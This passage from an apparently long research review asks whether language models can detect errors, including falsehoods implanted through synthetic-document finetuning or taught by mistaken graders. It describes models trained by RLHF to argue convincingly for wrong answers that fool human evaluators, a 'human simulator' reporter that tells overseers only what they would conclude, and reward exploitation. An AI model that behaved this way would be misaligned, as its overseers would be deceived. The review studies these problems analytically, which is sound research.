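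*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model with an implanted belief may only be role-playing, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. The gravity model is a clear case of dependence on context. Researchers have to test for an implanted belief with much the same methods they would use for any other belief of a model, and these methods have the same weaknesses here. Linear probes on the document-trained models don't settle the question either, because some probes could still separate most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

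The comparisons are evidence against the possibility that a model is only pretending and would stop if asked or if stopping would prevent harm. They cannot rule out a role that training has made so habitual that neither a request nor the prospect of harm would end it. But for someone who needs a model to find errors, such a role would be as bad as a sincere belief.

### What the failures show about checking

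The claims that best survived these challenges were the hardest for a model to check. Physics provides many independent reasons to reject an inverse-cube law. A model has very little evidence about whether Kansas voters passed an amendment except reports of the vote and its aftermath, and the training directly contradicted those reports. A person who had read thousands of consistent forged reports might fail in the same way, and that would not show that the person couldn't check an argument.

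Subtle false claims are a better test of error detection, because a model may know other facts that count against them. One such claim is that concrete repairs its cracks by absorbing methane from the air. A model that knew methane makes up only about two parts per million of air might doubt that concrete could absorb enough. Models trained on documents asserting these subtle falsehoods usually failed to detect them too. But the original Llama could reject them by remembering the accepted explanation, and the tests don't show whether it would have doubted them on chemical grounds alone. So it is unclear whether the training removed an ability to check the claims or only the memory of the accepted explanation.

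The scoring adds some uncertainty to all of these rates. A single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged the answers, and the researchers discarded those it found ambiguous. If 40 answers out of 100 supported the false claim, 10 supported the true one and 50 were ambiguous, the belief rate would be 80% (40 of the remaining 50). For events after the cutoff, the published rates also exclude refusals, which made up about 20% of the trained models' responses and about 50% of the original model's.

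The paper also notes that its experiments covered isolated facts. Many conclusions that developers want a model to hold belong to a larger system of claims or concern values. A false claim within such a system would contradict more of what the model knows, which might make it easier to detect. But other false claims in the system might support it, as the details of a universe context do.

### Follow-ups in 2026

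Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, repeated the single-claim training on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim, as a baseline for a method that trains a model to adopt any claim placed in its prompt. They gave their judge descriptions of the true world and the false world without labelling them as true or false, a sensible precaution against bias toward the truth.

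Some test questions assumed the truth. For the false claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, one question asked which ferry routes give the best view of the city from the water. A model that holds the claim has to reject the question's premise. In a second test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources said the opposite, and the claim counted as held only if the model asserted it at the start and again after both objections. The single-claim models resisted more than models that had only received the claim in a prompt, as Slocum and colleagues had found. But the objections appealed to authority and gave no reasons, so this test measures stubbornness better than the ability to follow an argument.

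*Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports more trouble getting models to apply implanted claims. Højmark and Scheurer, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, mostly trained OpenAI's gpt-oss models. These recalled the implanted information well when asked directly, but when given a task, they often acted as if they had never learned it. For example, documents stating that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect on how a model rewrites TypeScript code. Documents that mentioned TypeScript and the specific practice worked better.

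These practitioners' notes are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that Slocum and colleagues' generality results depend partly on how closely the tasks resemble the claim. The trading task, which mentioned percentage levels, resembled it closely.

Højmark and Scheurer dropped the marker, and sometimes the web texts, to make models use the information more. Slocum and colleagues had found that models trained without these precautions raise the claim in unrelated conversations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which using fewer synthetic documents or adding more unrelated text makes the implanted subject less dominant in a model's activations but also affects how strongly the model holds the claim.

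Both 2026 studies found side effects that matter for error detection. In Højmark and Scheurer's study, 2% to 10% of the larger gpt-oss model's outputs ended in gibberish, and some of the trained models scored worse on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following.

Sutradhar and Roger found that the single-claim models had become worse at telling real names from fictional ones, even though their scores on three standard benchmarks had not changed measurably. They gave models the words "Is *e* real or fictional? It is", with a name in place of *e*, and measured the probability that the next word was "real". They subtracted the average probability for 24 fictional names from the average for 24 real ones, so a score of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none. Some of the fictional names were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, such as the Ondari River.

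Training a model on one falsehood can weaken its ability to recognise others, and ordinary benchmarks may not reveal this. This makes the critique results harder to interpret, since a model that misses the implanted falsehood may have become worse at finding falsehoods in general. Giving the model texts with errors on unrelated subjects, before and after the training, would show whether its general ability to find errors had declined.

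## Falsehoods already present in the training text

Ordinary training text contains many falsehoods, including popular misconceptions, findings that journals have since retracted, and mistakes that nobody has noticed. These are harder to study than implanted falsehoods, such as those Slocum and colleagues wrote, because researchers don't control how often they appear and the same training text often contains the correction. A model that rejects a familiar myth may have found a reason to doubt it, or it may only be repeating an article that debunks it.

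### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions are meant to provoke *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that are likely in the text a model trained on. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. People often write this, so a better fit to the training text could make the answer more likely. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643), but it made that mistake because it had failed to learn multiplication, and a model that fitted its training text better would make fewer such mistakes.

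The results matched that prediction. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave true answers to 20% of the questions, compared with 37% for a version with 350 million. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The largest GPT-3 got the best score of any model, 58%, when its prompt encouraged truthful answers. A person with internet access scored 94%.

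"No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks count as truthful in these scores, and small models gave more of these answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 14% for the smallest GPT-3 and 18% for the largest. The helpful prompt raised that share only to 21%, although it nearly tripled the truthfulness score. Evasive answers don't explain the whole decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities the models gave to true and false answers.

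Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 reliably got right, so the remaining questions might have been hard because of quirks in their wording. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores.

Later training reversed the trend. Lin and colleagues added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences, and an Anthropic model trained to behave as if prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both scored higher than GPT-3, and at the largest sizes truthfulness rose with size. Without the extra training, Anthropic's model became less truthful as its size increased. The original finding therefore describes models trained only to imitate general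 web text and does not show that larger models are generally less truthful.

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest, because its questions and answers have been public since 2021 and a recent model may have trained on them. Even in 2021, a right answer was weak evidence that a model could detect errors. Lin and colleagues cite Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions as their source for the question about cracking knuckles, and a model can imitate that page as easily as the myth.

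### Retracted articles

A retracted article is one that a journal has withdrawn from the scientific record, usually because of fraud, a serious mistake, plagiarism or an ethical violation. Its claim may still be true, but readers should no longer rely on the article as evidence.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 217 widely discussed articles, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or under criticism. They gave it each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to grade the research on the four-star scale that British universities use. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four. The researchers also accidentally submitted two articles with a retraction notice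 in place of the abstract. These averaged just over one star, which suggests that the model could use a notice in the prompt, although the low scores may also reflect the lack of any research to grade.

The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It called the claim true in 44% of replies, gave qualified support in 23%, and called it false in 1%. It endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of this species is a forgery and the article was retracted in 2012. The model was more cautious about some health claims, including three about COVID-19. The study didn't test claims from sound articles for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the model trusted retracted claims less than others.

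In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether three models without web access could identify retracted articles from their titles and abstracts. Journals had retracted the 161 prominent articles before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. For ordinary articles, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of almost 49,000 usable answers. All three identified the same 14 retracted articles, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such match. The models therefore had some memory of the retractions, but they usually gave wrong details about them. When they denied a retraction, they often said only that the abstract didn't mention one.

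Konradin Metze and colleagues tested whether 21 chatbots could identify retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They listed the 50 most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, his 50 most cited valid papers, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. These controls are harder than ordinary articles, which a model could separate from the retracted papers by fame or controversy alone. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes, so they may have been responding to the author's identity as well as the article.

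Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested three chat services that can look things up. For each of 93 retracted articles about stem cells, they asked the services which study had reached the article's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted articles and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both numbers). Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted articles and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 found only one of the articles and invented references in 82 answers. None of the three described any of 20 valid articles as retracted. ChatGPT included links in some answers, so it may have found the retraction notices online.

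*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles. Each tool had five tasks per article, from giving an overview of the topic to explaining the retraction. ChatGPT 5 completed all five correctly for eight articles, and three tools designed for research did so for none. The tools included between two and eight of the 15 articles in their overviews without a warning. The researchers didn't ask the tools whether any valid articles had been retracted, so a tool that called every article retracted would have done well on that question.

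In the experiments with implanted facts, a warning at the top of a document mostly failed to stop a model from learning the falsehood below it. A retraction notice is often further from the claim, in a separate document, and many pages that repeat the claim never mention the notice, so it is unsurprising that models still repeat retracted findings. But studies of these repeated findings mostly test whether a model remembers or looks up a correction. A model that does neither might still find the flaw if it read the whole paper.

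### Searching published papers for errors

Thelwall gave the same three models the full text of the ordinary articles and asked whether they contained "clear errors" in their research methods. The models reported such errors in 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. He checked 30 articles and found that some of the reports were wrong and others were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex to settle. The number of errors a model reports is therefore a poor measure of how many there are or how well the model can find them.

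Tests with known errors are more informative. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors. The papers' authors had admitted every error, either by withdrawing a preprint or by replying to a critic on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Human annotators confirmed that a reader could identify each error from the paper alone. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv with a comment specifying the mistake.

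Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, reused 29 errors from Son and colleagues' collection, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. They compared a single request to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). PAT divides a paper into segments, has Gemini-based agents review each one at length, and merges their reports.

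In the table, *recall* is the share of the known errors that a model found, and *precision* is the share of its reported errors that are real. The first two rows give results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that had the highest recall in both studies.

| Study | System | Known errors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | o3 | 91 in 83 papers | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Zhang and Abernethy | o3 | The stated error in each of 245 papers | 48.2% | 29.5%, as estimated by two models |
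| Jayaram and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 in 26 papers | 55.2% | Not reported |
| Jayaram and colleagues | PAT | 29 in 26 papers | 89.7% | Not reported |

These percentages do not show a rise from 21% to 90% in a year, because the 21.1% covers every kind of error, including 27 duplicated figures that o3 missed in all four attempts. For equations and proofs, o3 found 62.6% of errors in four attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of similar errors in one attempt, under a more lenient grader. The gain from PAT is better established, because Jayaram and colleagues used the same papers and the same grader for both systems. PAT found 26 errors, compared with 16 for the single request. In a paper on dual Banach spaces (a topic in mathematical analysis), the single request accepted a false claim that PAT refuted by constructing a counterexample.

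The result can change considerably depending on who judges whether a model's report describes the known error. Zhang and Abernethy had two models judge o3's reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro credited o3 with finding the right error in 80% of the papers, and o3 itself did so in 50%. In one case, an author had mentioned a mistake in equation 13, and Gemini accepted a report about an unnumbered equation because it was "extremely likely" to be the same one. The published 48.2% counts only the papers on which both judges agreed.

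The precision figures are less certain. At 6.1%, a user would read about 15 false reports for every true one. Son and colleagues counted any reported error outside their list as false, so a real mistake that a paper's authors had never acknowledged would lower the score, though the researchers thought such cases very unlikely. The 29.5% figure depends on two models' opinions, with no answer key to check them against.

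None of the three tests included papers known to be sound, so they give no false-alarm rate for such papers. But a model couldn't get high recall by objecting to every paper, because it had to name the particular mistake. Zhang and Abernethy also limited the model to five reports per paper.

### Recalling a correction or detecting an error

A model may find a known error because it has already read the correction. The papers in Zhang and Abernethy's study date from 2007 to 2024, and their withdrawal comments are public, so o3 could have learned from its training text that a lemma was wrong. Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search, which stopped the models from looking up the comments but couldn't remove what they had already learned.

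They argue that models rarely memorise individual documents, because the training text is enormous and training passes over it only a few times. Thelwall's results partly support this. If models can't recall most of the best-known retractions, they are unlikely to recall many comments on obscure preprints. But he tested open-weight models and gave them only a title and abstract. A full paper contains many more cues, and the faulty lemma might prompt a model to recall the comment.

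Dates can separate the two explanations. What matters is the order of three events: the paper's publication, its correction and the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Order of events | What the training text could contain | What finding the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, correction, cutoff | The claim and its correction | Recall or detection |
| Publication, cutoff, correction | The claim only | Detection of an error in a claim the model may have learned |
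| Cutoff, publication, correction | Neither | Detection in an unfamiliar paper |

The second case is the most relevant to endorsed conclusions, because the model could have learned the claim in training without the correction. A failure in the first case is still informative, because it means the model neither recalled the correction nor detected the error.

Comparing hit rates across these cases is risky because the papers may differ in other ways. For example, errors that people find quickly may also be easier for a model to find. A better test is to give the same papers to two models with different training cutoffs. Suppose the older model finds 20% of the errors whose corrections were published after both cutoffs, and the newer one finds 35%. This 15-point gain can't come from reading the corrections. Suppose also that the older model finds 20% of the errors whose corrections were published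 between the two cutoffs, and the newer one finds 50%. If the newer model's ability to find errors improved equally on both sets, the other 15 points of this 30-point gain come from recalling the corrections.

In a test of error detection, the date that matters is that of the first public criticism, which may be long before the retraction. In Thelwall and colleagues' set of 217 articles, 14 had a retraction, correction or first critical comment after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff, but six of these had already attracted published concerns before it. Stated cutoffs are also approximate. Thelwall and colleagues left nine months between the retractions and the cutoffs to give the models a fair chance of having read about the retractions. A detection test needs a similar gap after the cutoff, before the first criticism appears.

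For some models, researchers can search the training data for a correction instead of relying on dates. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeating an invalidated scientific claim. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it for the retraction notice.

Son and colleagues used papers from 2024 onwards to avoid overlap with GPT-4o's training text. Jayaram and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on some of these papers in 2026, by which time both the papers and their corrections could have entered Gemini's training text. PAT also uses Google search in its final stage, which might return a retraction notice. The results for Gemini and PAT are therefore weaker evidence of error detection than their higher recall suggests.

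Another solution is to create errors that have no published correction. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, producing 713 pairs of a paper and an error that undermines one of its main claims. But the original papers may be in the training text, so a model could object to an altered passage only because it differs from the one it learned. Machine-written errors may also be easier or harder to find than those scientists make.

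Unpublished manuscripts avoid these difficulties, because they contain their authors' own mistakes and nobody has published a correction. Before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, Jayaram and colleagues offered authors a review by PAT, which then ran on an earlier Gemini model. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 manuscripts. Among the authors who answered a survey, 12% of 124 at STOC and 35% of 733 at ICML said PAT had found a substantial gap in their theory, one that took more than an hour to fix. One respondent said the authors had missed a simple bug for months and had to change or add seven or eight pages because of it.

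Such cases are hard to explain as recall of a correction. But fewer than one in five authors responded, satisfied authors may have been more likely to do so, and nobody knows how many errors PAT missed. Only 56% of the STOC respondents and 65% of those at ICML said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. The manuscripts were also new to the model, so its successes show that it could find errors in unfamiliar arguments, but not how often a model finds an error in a published claim that it learned before anyone had corrected it. None of the recall figures above isolates that case.

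## Models trained by evaluators who make mistakes

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model a false conclusion if the grader is mistaken. Suppose the grader learned the period of a pendulum from the misprinted page. The grader then gives full marks to answers that use 2π√(g/L) and none to correct answers. After this training, the model may believe the misprint, or it may still have the correct formula and have learned what this grader approves of, and we can't tell which from the marks.

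The main experiments on this problem date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. More recent work has confirmed some of the findings and weakened others.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, so the video looks the same as if the diamond had stayed on its pedestal. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore add another part to the network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on questions that people have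 already answered.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's inferences about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the forecast video to predict what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions. If people answered all of them correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both match every answer and earn the same reward. If the video fooled people on 50 questions, the translator matches 950 answers and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem remains even with perfect answers. They claim only that nothing in the reward rules out the simulator, not that training would produce it.

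A human simulator would be a poor reviewer because it objects only when the evaluator would. It can't catch more errors than the evaluator does, even though the network contains the information needed to do better. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a pair of cases that would expose a simulator. In one, a diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. The simulator has to give the same answer in both cases. Researchers can run this test only where they know more than the evaluator who supplied the training signal, because they need to know which case is which.

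### Random and systematic mistakes

The harm from an evaluator's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose an evaluator labels statements as true or false and gets a random 20% of them wrong. If a model gives probability *q* to the correct label, its average loss is −0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.8. The model that fits these labels best therefore gives the correct label the higher probability every time, so its answers are 100% accurate even though its training labels were only 80% accurate. Rewards work the same way, since a right answer earns the reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%.

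Now suppose the evaluator mislabels every medical statement, and these make up 20% of the statements, but labels everything else correctly. The labels are again 80% accurate, but the model that fits them best also mislabels every medical statement. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but it makes these consistent mistakes easier to learn.

When a question has many possible answers, models can learn the correct one even if most of the training answers are random mistakes. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learning to add long numbers still performed well with up to 80% of the training answers replaced at random. The 20% that stayed correct would still far outnumber any particular wrong answer. Answers generated by the models did more harm than randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy, because the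 models' mistakes were biased in particular directions.

A model can average out mistakes in its training data without detecting them. For example, it can learn addition from noisy answers without ever judging that a particular answer is wrong. Somebody could later find the bad answers by comparing them with the model's own, but that wouldn't show whether the model would object to them if asked.

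People's mistakes usually depend on the item, since some questions are more confusing than others. They are not usually purely random or confined to one subject. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) points out that an earlier study compared label errors with spelling and grammar errors across three families of language models, but did not vary the structure of the label errors.

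### A judge that was wrong about fruit

In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, a summer 2023 project, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues studied an evaluator with an extreme systematic error. Their models read a short passage and answered a question about it, such as which plant family the cherry tree belongs to. Some questions came from an existing collection, and GPT-4 wrote additional questions about fruit. The researchers trained two judges from Llama 2 7B, one on correct labels and the other on labels they had flipped for the fruit questions only, so the second judge learned to approve false answers about fruit and reject true ones.

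The researchers then trained models of several sizes, up to GPT-3.5-Turbo, to give answers that the flawed judge would rate as true. They either fine-tuned a model on answers that the judge accepted or rewarded it according to the probability the judge gave that its answer was true. Fruit questions made up between 0% and 100% of the roughly 2,600 training examples.

Models trained on a mixture of fruit and other questions gave false answers to new questions mainly when the questions were about fruit. Larger models confined the falsehoods to fruit more precisely and needed fewer fruit examples to learn what the judge wanted. When all the training questions were about fruit, the falsehoods spread to other subjects, and GPT-3.5 answered only 13% of the test questions truthfully. Adding two correct examples to the prompt, neither about fruit, raised this to 27% and raised Llama 2 7B's score from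 15% to 48%. The models could therefore still give many of the right answers that training had led them to avoid.

One test measured something close to error detection. The researchers showed each model a passage, a question and an answer, asked "Are you sure?" and forced it to reply yes or no. GPT-3.5 trained without fruit questions rejected false answers and confirmed true ones. When trained only on fruit questions, it did the reverse on every subject. Smaller models replied roughly at random.

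A reviewer that flags every correct answer and no wrong one has a hit rate of 0% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, but reversing its verdicts would make them all correct. A model can be consistently wrong in this way only if it can tell correct answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's replies are therefore better evidence of a remaining ability to detect errors than the smaller models' random replies, even though GPT-3.5's verdicts were less useful.

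The researchers also looked for signs that the models didn't believe their false answers. A model that contradicts a passage, and then changes its answer to contradict a passage that states the opposite, must be using the information it denies. The researchers report many such cases but give no count, and one of their published examples is muddled. After reading that apples have high potassium, GPT-3.5 denied that apples have low potassium, which agrees with the passage, but then said that apples are not a good source of potassium.

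Other cases left it unclear how far the model had come to believe what the judge rewarded. A trained GPT-3.5 said that bananas are green whether the passage called them yellow or green. It recommended a banana to an artist who wanted to add yellow to a painting, but suggested an apple for a girl whose favourite colour was yellow.

### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied mistakes that don't follow such a simple rule. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. The small model stood in for human evaluators who may one day have to grade models more capable than themselves.

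They measured the student's success with the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and a ceiling that the student closes. The ceiling is the accuracy the same large model reaches when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling despite the bad labels. In a test with images, the supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, scored 56.6%. A classifier built on a newer network scored 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones, so its PGR was 4.1/7.1, or about 0.58. A stronger network trained on AlexNet's labels scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. A more accurate student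 can therefore recover less of its gap.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when they were only slightly stronger than their supervisors. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

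Some of the language tasks tested the model's ability to judge. In one, the model read a science question with a proposed answer and said whether the answer was correct. High accuracy on this task requires recognising wrong answers, but not locating or explaining the error.

The PGR doesn't show how often a student contradicts its supervisor's right and wrong labels. Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of items correctly in a true-or-false task, and the student contradicts half of the wrong labels and a tenth of the right ones. If we treat the wrong labels as errors to detect, the student's hit rate is 50% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Its accuracy is 78%, so with a ceiling of 90% its PGR is 0.4. A student that contradicted only 27% of the wrong labels and none of the right ones would have the same PGR.

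Burns and colleagues measured agreement separately for items that the supervisor got right and wrong. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students had copied some of the mistakes. On the chatbot task, students much stronger than their supervisors improved and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 points on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

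The researchers also tried adding a term to the loss that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The term reinforces the student's predictions whether or not they are right, so it could also entrench the student's errors. It helped little or reduced performance when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor.

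These results show that a model can learn to give correct answers from partly wrong labels, but not that it detected which labels were wrong, because the student models only answered test items and were never given a label to judge. However, a linear probe trained on correct labels found more correct answers in the student models' activations than the models gave.

### Why size had opposite effects

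Larger models copied the judge's mistakes about fruit more precisely, but larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The likely reason is that "be wrong about fruit" is a simple rule, which a more capable model can learn from fewer examples. A small supervisor's mistakes depend on what it finds difficult. A larger student finds different things difficult, so it has no simple way to predict them, and in training they act more like random noise.

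Burns and colleagues tested this idea in a simplified experiment by training simple classifiers, the students, on a model's activations. Some of the wrong labels came from supervisors that used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce their mistakes perfectly. Other wrong labels were random, and a third set mixed the two kinds. How much more accurate a student was than its labels depended on the kind of mistake as well as the number, and students generalised better when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

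Human mistakes may be easy for language models to imitate. During pretraining, a model gets a lot of practice predicting what people write, including their mistakes, but little practice predicting the mistakes of a small model. Consistent with this, larger versions of GPT-3 repeated more popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results with small-model supervisors may overstate how well models would overcome the errors of human evaluators.

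### Choosing which labels to trust

Later research still finds that students can surpass weak supervisors, but that the supervisors' labels hold them back. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between these students and models trained on correct labels, and cites theoretical work that traces part of the gap to systematic mistakes the students inherit from the supervisor. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its mathematical framework, fine-tuning on biased labels does not produce a *consistent* estimate, meaning one that converges on the truth as the amount of data grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that students should not train for too long on weak labels, which agrees with the decline Burns and colleagues saw during training.

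Some newer methods try to identify which labels can be trusted, which is a form of error detection applied to the training data. *Trust Functions* treats identifying correct labels as the main difficulty, while *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) focuses on whether the strong model can already answer the question correctly. If it can't, a mismatch between its answer and the label is little reason to discard the label.

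The method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several supervisors and lets the student learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the best supervisor the most weight, although nothing in its training identified that supervisor as the best. Training starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree. This is a sensible way to avoid mistakes that only one supervisor makes, but it doesn't protect against mistakes they all share, and people share many misconceptions.

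### Wrong answers that persuade people

An evaluator's mistakes can also lead a model to produce answers whose errors are harder for people to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the grader is usually a *reward model* trained to imitate people's judgements.

The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs and was rewarded if they passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward imitated the researchers' evaluators, who in a pilot study had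 checked each program with only two or three simple tests.

People then judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task from both before and after the reinforcement learning. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run and test. The last two columns of the table count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved an answer | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
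|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but the evaluators missed many more of the models' errors. In the first row, the evaluators' hit rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. After training, they misjudged 58.5% of all the answers, which is worse than chance, so a general willingness to approve can't fully explain the result. Nor had they become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests.

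The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read but more often passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people much less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) identifies serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The training code also cut the passages to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model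 answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter (A or B).

They then reran the version with general preferences, giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original model's exploitation of its reward entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference. They didn't rerun the version with the other reward model or the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

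According to the critics, Wen and colleagues argue that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. This partly justifies limiting what the reward model sees. The evaluators in the study had the whole passage, but someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. The argument is a weaker justification for hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, and the paper had presented its training as standard practice.

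The human measurements still show that people can miss more errors after a model trains against a reward that can't check its answers. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, though the critics consider it plausible. They also measure whether evaluators can detect errors, not whether the model can. In most of the reading examples, the model lacked the text that would have shown its answer was wrong, so its persuasive arguments aren't evidence that it noticed an error and hid it. The corrected experiment measured only the accuracy of the model's answers. The critics didn't show those answers to people, so it is unknown whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers would be easier or harder for evaluators to catch than before.

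## Looking for disbelief in a model's activations

A model that outputs a false claim may still encode that the claim is false, as the probe on Burns and colleagues' student models suggested. If this also holds for models with an implanted false belief, a probe could reveal errors that do not appear in their answers even when someone asks for a critique.

### Models that err for Bob

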